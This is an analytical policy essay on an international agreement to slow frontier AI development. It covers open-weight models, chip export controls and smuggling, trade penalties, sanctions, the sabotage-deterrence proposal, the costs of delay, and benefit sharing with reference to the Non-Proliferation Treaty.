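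The July signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, since companies also use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They accept that taking answers unlawfully is a legitimate concern and want targeted legal and commercial rules against it. Amodei wants much the same, so the disagreement is smaller than the public argument suggested. An agreement that capped only training compute would still need such rules, because distillation lets a company get more capability from the compute it is allowed.

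### Competition, and where users would go

Open-weight developers argue that their models keep prices down. A startup that runs a free model pays only for computing, and closed providers have to compete with that price. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and depend less on a few suppliers.

Many signatories would benefit from this. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune. DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, also signed. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and users seem to want what the signatories describe. A US congressional advisory body, cited in Telecomlive's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, says Chinese models lead the usage rankings on the model platforms Hugging Face and OpenRouter because they are cheap.

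If Washington restricted American open models, users could switch to Chinese ones. A group of senators made a similar argument about closed models in an August letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wrote that the administration's unpredictable restrictions had made Chinese open-weight models more attractive.

This is a strong argument against American limits that China does not share, but a weak one against a joint agreement, which would hold Chinese companies to the same release rules. Users' only obvious alternatives would then be models that are already public or come from other countries.

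The House chairmen and the July signatories both want more American open-weight models, which would reduce dependence on China. These models would also add developers near the frontier and weights that nobody can recall once they are released. The security case against Chinese open models can therefore lead to a policy that makes a slowdown harder.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to give models away. They have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, so they would struggle to serve customers worldwide from their own data centers. With open weights, customers supply the chips. A company that is behind also loses fewer sales by publishing its weights, because customers who want the best model would have bought an American one anyway.

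The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described cheap technology as a way to create lasting dependence, according to the House chairmen. State funds and subsidized compute help the companies bear heavy losses. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Smalley that China is using this strategy because it is weaker at the frontier.

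The commercial and political explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more. If the state's main aim were to make other countries dependent, restricting exports of the best models would make sense only after many users relied on them. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July that Beijing was apparently weighing export limits that would cover open-weight models. So both governments are considering controls on open release, which could make common rules easier to negotiate.

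Chinese companies would still lose a lot under an agreement. A ban on releasing strong models would take away their main way to win foreign users, and a freeze would keep them in second place. They might prefer the current American restrictions, which they can try to get around, to limits that their own government enforced.

Those restrictions could already slow them considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. American companies could then halve their own pace without losing any of their lead over it.

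This would be a slowdown without an agreement, and it might not be stable. China would have little reason to trust a United States that was deliberately holding back Chinese companies, and more reason to develop its own chips. Once China had enough of them, the United States would lose its control over China's pace and much of its leverage in negotiations.

### Who would gain from a freeze

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes accusations that Anthropic wants to protect its closed-model business. Fortune (2026) describes another dispute in August, when the investor Gavin Baker went on a podcast co-hosted by Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, and repeated second-hand remarks attributed to Amodei. Amodei defended the company in a long reply.

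It is easier to work out when a company would profit from a freeze than to establish its motives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's lead over free models brings in $12 billion a year and that it spends $8 billion a year on research to stay ahead. A freeze would remove the research cost. If only closed developers stopped, however, open-weight developers would close that lead in about seven months, as estimated earlier.

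| Policy | Extra profit over three years |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | $12 billion |
| Freeze on closed developers only | $7 billion |
| Freeze on all developers | $36 billion |

The charge is therefore fair only if the freeze covers everyone, rather than just the leaders. The choice is awkward because a long slowdown needs a freeze on everyone to be effective. Such a freeze would most hurt companies that hoped to overtake the leader and startups that had not yet trained a large model.

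The first two of Anthropic's three proposals would slow its Chinese competitors, though the three would not lock in developers' current rankings. Amodei approves of proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, from safety tests. Strong open-weight models would still have more trouble passing than closed ones, because testers must assume that users will remove the safeguards. This difficulty reflects a real difference in risk, but it also helps companies that sell closed models. Anthropic supports some rules that would cost it money, including a training threshold that it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

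On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but each company may decide on its own to slow down. That distinction is hard to apply here. In an assurance game, a company slows down when it expects its rivals to do the same, and public statements help create that expectation. The subscribers see the same statements as signs of a deal. The framework that the September 4 letter asked laboratories to negotiate among themselves would carry more legal risk because it would be an explicit agreement.

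Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can share test methods without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But a binding limit on development is much harder to defend in court.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put a question to antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Regulators could tell companies which conversations are safe, but their guidance would probably not protect a private agreement to restrict development. A limit set by law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Consumers and smaller companies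 would also have a chance to object before it took effect.

### Supporting both pacing and open weights

The open-weights letter and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared four days apart (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Meta, OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Some of their employees, including the chief scientists of Meta and OpenAI, signed the pacing statement as individuals, so the overlap does not prove that any company has adopted both positions.

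As long as open models are well behind the frontier, a company can want the strongest AI research to slow down and still want hospitals and startups to have free access to last year's models. A release rule that compared new models with those already public would allow for both.

In other respects, the July signatories' positions fit less well with an agreement on pacing. They want the government to keep "the frontier plural" and to expand access to compute, which would give inspectors more developers to monitor. They also consider broad access to capable models good for security, whereas an agreement may need to keep some capabilities away from most people for a time.

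The tension would grow during a long slowdown as open-weight developers caught up with the frontier. A company that supported both positions would then have to accept either that limits apply to open models too or that anyone could download the most capable ones.

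## States that stay outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI chips. About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The two countries also account for nearly all the compute in Poleg's chart of frontier training, *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. But the remaining 18 percent probably equals around four million H100s, and a country with a small share of those could train a model the agreement forbids.

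### Who could undermine a slowdown

How much an outsider matters depends on what it can do.

| What the state can do | Examples | Danger to a slowdown | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build models near the frontier | China, if it refuses to join; otherwise France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | It overtakes the states that slowed down | About six months for China, perhaps two years for the others |
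| Host large data centers | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | A foreign developer trains there, or the host takes over the chips | Weeks, once a skilled team has access |
| Supply chips or chipmaking machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | It equips other outsiders | Months to years |
| Use and alter released models | Most other countries | Misuse and small improvements to old models | Now, but with little effect on the frontier |

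The times in the first row come from Scher and colleagues, who estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. China would therefore be by far the most urgent outsider to address if it refused to join.

The estimate of two years may be too long if training keeps needing less compute. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years, which 1,000 H100s could do in less than three months. Progress would probably slow once American and Chinese laboratories stopped looking for better methods, but nobody knows by how much.

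A country that hosts data centers may have plenty of chips but few people who know how to train a frontier model. In 2025 the UAE secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Even if each were only as fast as an H100, one year's supply could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days. American cloud companies own some of the data centers in such countries, so the US can enforce its laws there unless the host government seizes them.

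Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines would not break a slowdown by themselves, but an agreement needs their cooperation to deny chips to anyone else. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Including Taiwan would be difficult because Beijing claims the island and would not accept it as a party in its own right.

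### What chip controls have achieved

Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to a state outside the agreement is the mildest form of pressure. It works slowly because the state keeps the chips it already has, but new frontier models need more and more chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though its policy has changed direction several times.

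| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Abandons a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries |
| August 2025 | Lets Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Approves sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 for a 25 percent share |
| January 2026 | Considers advanced chip exports to China case by case instead of normally refusing them |
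| November 2026 | Restricts overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies |

The H200 is the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for China (McGuire, *China’s AI Chip Deficit*). In July, a US official told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside mainland China to help domestic chipmakers (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Nvidia still expected no data-center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). So Chinese policy has been the main limit on legal sales this year.

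Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then corrected for doubtful allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how much each sells. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. It is reassuring that these are fairly close, but both rest on guesses about what nobody has observed. For example, Epoch AI assumes that investigators find about 25 percent of diverted chips, but considers 10 to 80 percent plausible.

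The $160 million network that Gomes describes was a small part of the illicit trade, and far more hardware has evaded the controls than that case alone would suggest. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment traces only $510 million worth to China. Trade records also suggest diversion, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

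Chinese factories cannot yet replace the chips that the controls keep out. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

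Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. The company has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Export controls have kept China well behind the United States, but a treaty with a fixed cap would require keeping states outside it below an absolute limit. On paper, Huawei's 2026 chip output alone could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days.

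The rules' thresholds also show how far apart the two aims are. The abandoned Biden-era rule would have let a company in most countries buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). That many chips could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 days.

The November rule on overseas data centers applies only above a set level of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That level is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. This threshold is reasonable for protecting a lead in AI, but far too high for enforcing the draft treaty.

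### Leaks, allies and retaliation

When the United States tightens controls in one region, smuggling moves to another. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that it appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted sales to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023. They expected the next controls to push it toward India, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia. The November rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying American companies there.

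Enforcement has been uneven too. On November 23, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly supplied American chips to Chinese customers. The department had reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

Suppliers in other countries also have to cooperate. The Netherlands tightened its own export controls in April 2025, even though nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up sales for a policy that Washington undermines with its own deals. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) similarly warns that Washington might struggle to ask credibly for such sacrifices again.

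An outsider with valuable exports can also retaliate by restricting them. From April to June 2025, Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets disrupted car factories. The White House then rolled back several technology controls, including some on chip design software, according to the risk analysts at RANE (2025). SemiAnalysis reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart Chinese shipments.

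If China joined an agreement, several of these problems would shrink. The largest destination for smuggled chips would be inside the agreement, and outsiders could not turn to Huawei instead of Nvidia. Countries such as France and the UAE make no leading AI chips of their own, so a joint American and Chinese embargo would be much harder for them to escape than the current controls are for China. The embargo still could not take away the chips they have already bought.

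### Trading throttling for pacing

Chip controls might also help bring China into the agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" (cutting the supply that China's AI industry depends on) to get an agreement that binds both countries.

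In the earlier two-state example, racing alone gives a state an advantage of A = 9, and a freeze lowers the second-place state's payoff by F = 3. That state gets −5 by complying and −3 by racing. The threat of throttling therefore makes complying the better choice only if throttling would reduce the payoff from racing by an amount T greater than 2.

But this works only if the United States stops throttling China when China complies. If the restrictions stay, China loses T whether or not it complies, and still does better by racing. American officials who value the restrictions as a way to stay ahead would be reluctant to give them up, and China knows this. A credible offer would probably need to specify which restrictions will end and when.

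Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies, which gives some idea of how much pressure the United States could apply.

| | Looser controls | Strict, well-enforced controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

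Strict controls would leave China with about 70 percent less compute in 2030 if its own chipmaking grows slowly, but only 40 percent less if it grows quickly, assuming American compute is the same in both scenarios. The threat could therefore become much weaker within a few years. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others argue that tighter controls speed this up by pushing China toward self-reliance.

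China has more to lose than the United States from a breakdown in the chip trade. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks. But the events of 2025 showed that Washington may give way first when American factories run out of parts. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. Threats from a government that keeps changing its policy are also less likely to persuade Beijing.

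### Trade penalties and the ozone precedent

Members of an agreement can go further and restrict ordinary trade with outsiders. The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties.

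Under these rules, a country outside the agreement that wanted to keep making CFCs would lose most of its customers, and one that wanted to keep using them would lose its suppliers. Every country had joined by 2009, partly because of these trade rules and partly because chemical companies developed substitutes and richer members helped pay for poorer ones to switch.

The economist William Nordhaus examined broader penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In the paper's model, club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each of 15 regions joins if it would be better off inside. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs cut emissions very little, because each region prefers to leave the cuts to others.

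Small tariffs change the result considerably. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent is enough for all regions to join. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieves most of the possible benefit. At $100, compliance costs so much that even a 10 percent tariff does not secure full participation.

An AI agreement may resemble the $100 case. Suppose an outsider has an economy of $1 trillion and exports $200 billion of goods to the members each year. A 2 percent tariff would cost it at most about $4 billion a year, and a 10 percent tariff about $20 billion. If its government expects unrestricted AI to add 3 percent to the economy, or $30 billion, it would rather stay out and bear either tariff than join. A government that also expects a military advantage would accept a higher tariff.

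A more serious flaw in the comparison with CFCs and carbon is that a single holdout could defeat an AI agreement. If countries responsible for 95 percent of CFC emissions join, the ozone layer gets most of the benefit. But if countries with 95 percent of AI compute slow down, a developer using the other 5 percent might still build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. A tariff could therefore fail for AI even if it persuades nearly every country to join.

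AI is also harder to stop at a border than CFCs. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator, but a developer outside the agreement can sell AI services over the internet through a company in a member state. Members could ban their own cloud and payment companies from dealing with known offenders. This would work best against large commercial developers and would hardly affect a military laboratory with no customers.

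### Financial sanctions

Sanctions can cut a state outside the agreement off from banks, freeze its assets abroad and stop its officials and researchers from traveling. The United States can also punish foreign companies that keep doing business with that state. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions and visa bans among the tools for their proposed agreement.

Sanctions over the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea have had mixed results. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to reduce its installed uranium centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreed limits. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006 and five more by 2017, despite repeated UN sanctions.

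Timing is a bigger problem for AI. The UN first sanctioned Iran over its nuclear program in 2006, nine years before the deal, whereas Scher and colleagues expect a state outside the agreement to catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions are also weakest against states already under sanctions. Russia and North Korea have less trade left to lose than France or the UAE, though existing sanctions make it harder for them to buy chips.

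Sanctions on states outside the agreement would work only if members were willing to impose them on valuable partners. If the leading AI developer outside the agreement were French, other EU countries would share the cost of any serious trade dispute, and the United States would have to decide whether to damage relations with most of its military allies.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most forceful proposal, set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rival states to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

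Rivals would start by spying on a suspicious project. They could then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider damage the model or the chips, and next launch cyberattacks on the data center's power supply or cooling. Physical attacks would be among the last steps. A state that expected such attacks would have little reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centers away from cities and allowing more transparency.

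Sabotage has sometimes delayed dangerous technology. The Stuxnet computer worm probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret nuclear weapons program.

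An AI project could recover quickly from an interrupted training run, because developers save copies of the model throughout training and might lose only hours of work. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to destroy the copies or a large number of chips. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubted that states could see enough of each other's projects, or damage them reliably enough, for the threat of sabotage to work.

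Misjudgment is the greater danger. Suppose a state believes a foreign project has probability p of causing a disaster that would do the state 100 units of harm. An attack would stop the project 60 percent of the time, and the expected harm from retaliation is 20 units. Attacking looks worthwhile when 60p is greater than 20, or when p is above about 33 percent. A government that was 50 percent sure would therefore attack, and if its estimates were accurate, half of such attacks would hit projects that would not have caused a disaster.

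Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state might miss a rival's breakthrough because it came from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data center, or might mistake ordinary work for a rush to build superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025) whether threats to destroy AI facilities would keep the competition stable. A state that fears an attack has reason to disperse and hide its data centers, which would make them harder to monitor.

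MAIM would be easier to manage with an agreement than without one. In the example, inspections that lowered p from 50 to 30 percent would remove the reason to attack. An innocent state would therefore have a strong motive to let inspectors in, even if it never joined the agreement. Governments could also agree on red lines in advance, which no rivals have done for AI yet.

If a small state stayed outside the agreement, a threat to attack it would be more credible, because it could not retaliate as the United States or China could, but the threat would also be easier to abuse. France, Britain and India, however, have nuclear weapons. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and France and Britain could each veto a resolution against themselves.

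### Two powers making the rules

Scher and colleagues' draft includes all these kinds of pressure. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the materials for making them, use sanctions and other standard international pressure, and "disrupt" work on superintelligence if necessary. The draft aims for every country to join. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all would, because of American and Chinese influence and the benefits of membership. They also expect that the coalition could suppress dangerous projects in the rest.

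Other countries could reasonably ask why the United States and China should set the limits. As the only initial members of the Executive Council, the two would bind countries that had no vote, after building most of the world's frontier models and chips for themselves. The ban on large training runs would apply to everyone, but the United States and China would enter the freeze with the strongest companies, and other countries would have to wait to catch up.

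States may stay outside an agreement they consider unfair, as India has with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognizes five nuclear powers and forbids other members to build nuclear weapons. India called it discriminatory and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. The Biden-era chip rule caused similar resentment on a smaller scale. India and Israel complained that it left them out of the most favored group, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended a clearer path into that group, partly to avoid the impression that Washington wanted to exclude poorer countries permanently.

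Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can change the rules quickly, which matters when better training methods can make a compute cap obsolete within a few years. They also point out that any agreement has to satisfy the two leading powers, and say that other states with significant power or leverage over AI development may join the council later.

A small council would have more trouble enforcing its rules, though. It would need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, memory chips from Korea and help from customs officers in Malaysia, and countries that see the rules as imposed on them will put less effort into catching smugglers. Those countries would also have to take the two powers' word that both were complying. Their rivalry would give each power a reason to expose cheating by the other, but not an arrangement that suited them both.

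Giving the main chip suppliers and a few large developing countries seats on the council would reduce these problems but slow its decisions. Another option is to follow the Montreal Protocol, whose members could exempt a non-party from most of the trade restrictions if it showed that it was following the same rules. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell chips to a country that accepts the limits and inspections but refuses to sign a treaty written by the United States and China.

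## Sharing benefits without giving away the lead

An agreement to slow AI development would delay new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, and some countries would lose much more from the delay than others. Penalties can discourage countries from staying outside the agreement, but they don't make up for this loss. Sharing the benefits of existing AI might, though some kinds of sharing would also help a country break the agreement.

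### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that delaying more advanced AI by a year means losing 1 unit of benefits, and that a catastrophe would destroy a future worth 50 units. If the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by d, it saves 50d units on average, so it is worthwhile when d is above 1/50, or 2 percentage points.

The lost benefits could include many lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 62 million people die each year and argues that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging. In the paper's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Someone who wanted only to maximize their expected lifespan would prefer launching it now to never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone was above 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years,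 the cutoff would be 33 percent.

A short wait is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. By Bostrom's figures, about 2.5 percent of people would die during a year's delay. If an immediate launch had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the delay would have to cut that chance by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the chance were 80 percent, a cut of about 0.4 points would be enough, because those who died waiting would have had little chance of a long life anyway.

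In most of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best wait is a few years at most. In many, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, when researchers can study the actual system. An early pause might backfire if people decided it had been pointless and refused a later one.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this analysis ignores future generations and what people actually want. Haggstrom thinks that most people would reject even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years, and that superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for delay. If the future is worth 500 units instead of 50, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by just 0.2 percentage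 points. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, and says the analysis does not by itself support particular policies.

The hardest number to estimate is how much risk a year's delay would remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggested about 1 percent, which would be half the break-even figure if it means one percentage point. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is far more optimistic in one of its examples, where a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. It calculates that probability as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, or the danger added up over time, and the pause lowers H from 1.386 to 0.511. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real effect.

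Removing even a small risk could justify a large sacrifice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of the risk, an ideal planner would give up at least 10 percent of the world's consumption every year to avoid it. A delay might cost less than that, but it would probably remove only part of the risk.

### Why states would disagree

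The next table keeps the future at 50 units and changes the cost of delay. The costs are invented.

| Case | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average state | 1 | 2 points |
| Poor state that would get new AI quickly | 2 | 4 points |
| Poor state that would get new AI late | 0.4 | 0.8 points |
| Leading state, which also loses 1.5 by giving up part of its lead | 2.5 | 5 points |
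| Average state, if existing models supply half the year's gains | 0.5 | 1 point |

Bostrom argues that poor, old and sick people have the most reason to want superintelligence early, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. This applies to people in poor countries only if the technology reaches them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people could miss out.

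People give up less in a slowdown if they can keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that AI will bring further benefits even if its capabilities stop advancing, and suggests sharing those benefits as part of an international agreement. Medical progress would help most. In one of Bostrom's examples, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a lower risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. Sharing medical tools could therefore make a long slowdown easier to accept, while also rewarding states for joining.

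### What could be shared

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the income from those systems. The three differ a lot in how easily the provider can withdraw them and how much they would help a state that broke the agreement.

| What is shared | Who benefits most | Who can withdraw it | Effect on a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
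| Paid or free access to closed models | People and firms with internet access | The provider or its government, within days | Small, though users could distill the model |
| Cloud computing | Local developers and universities | The data center's owner or its government | Moderate, if nobody checks what users run |
| Chips | The state that receives them | Nobody, after delivery | Large; a finished data center could also save 4 to 12 months of building |
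| Narrow scientific tools | Hospitals, farms and laboratories | The provider, if it hosts them | Small for general AI, though some biology tools are dangerous |
| Weights | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody | Large, because the user skips the original training run |
| Income | Governments or households | The donor, by ending payments | Small, unless the recipient can buy chips |

The building times come from Finke, who reports that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center will take 12 months. Smaller ones can be faster.

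Shared benefits give a state a reason to comply only if it would lose them by cheating. In the earlier example, the state that a freeze keeps in second place gets −5 by complying and −3 by racing. Suppose the leader offers it benefits worth B, and it keeps a fraction k of them if it breaks the agreement. Complying is better for it when −5 + B > −3 + kB, that is, when (1 − k)B > 2.

If hosted access ends at once, a state that cheats keeps none of the benefits (k = 0), so benefits worth more than 2 are enough to deter it. If the state could keep half, they would have to be worth more than 4. With weights or delivered chips, it keeps everything (k = 1), and no amount is enough. Sharing weights or chips could even make cheating more attractive, because they help the state catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which shared technology draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise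 have avoided.

It is hard to share chips for peaceful use without also helping a breakout. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight. At a tenth of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s running a model with 100 billion weights could give 100 million people about 4,000 tokens (some 3,000 words) each per day. Running closer to peak speed, the same chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's cap, in three days.

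Cloud computing is safer because the owner can watch for large training runs and cut off access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends shared public data centers that explicitly serve developing countries, with priority for projects in the public interest. It also recommends open standards and contracts that let users move their work to another supplier. But computing power is of little use to a country without electricity, internet connections and trained people. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) therefore calls for more investment in the infrastructure countries need to run AI.

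Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on clinics or power lines if those are more urgent than AI. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They also consider a global fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests setting up such funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks.

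*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country where an AI company is headquartered is not the only one with a fair claim to its profits, because the company may depend on workers, data and minerals from many others. Governments may still be unwilling to pay. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

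Some of this sharing may happen without an agreement, because prices for AI services have been falling quickly and companies want customers in poorer countries. A state has no reason to accept limits in return for something it could soon buy cheaply, so an agreement would have to offer more than the market provides.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known agreement to trade technology for restraint. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they received a recognized right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognized nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

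Members got some of what the treaty promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has helped poorer countries use nuclear technology to treat cancer, breed crops and control insect pests. About 30 countries generate nuclear power, but they generally had to buy their reactors. Suppliers also restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment, which many developing countries considered a breach of the bargain. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, but none of the five powers has given up its weapons.

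Civilian nuclear aid sometimes made it easier to build a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where a European company was developing them to make reactor fuel, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for weapons.

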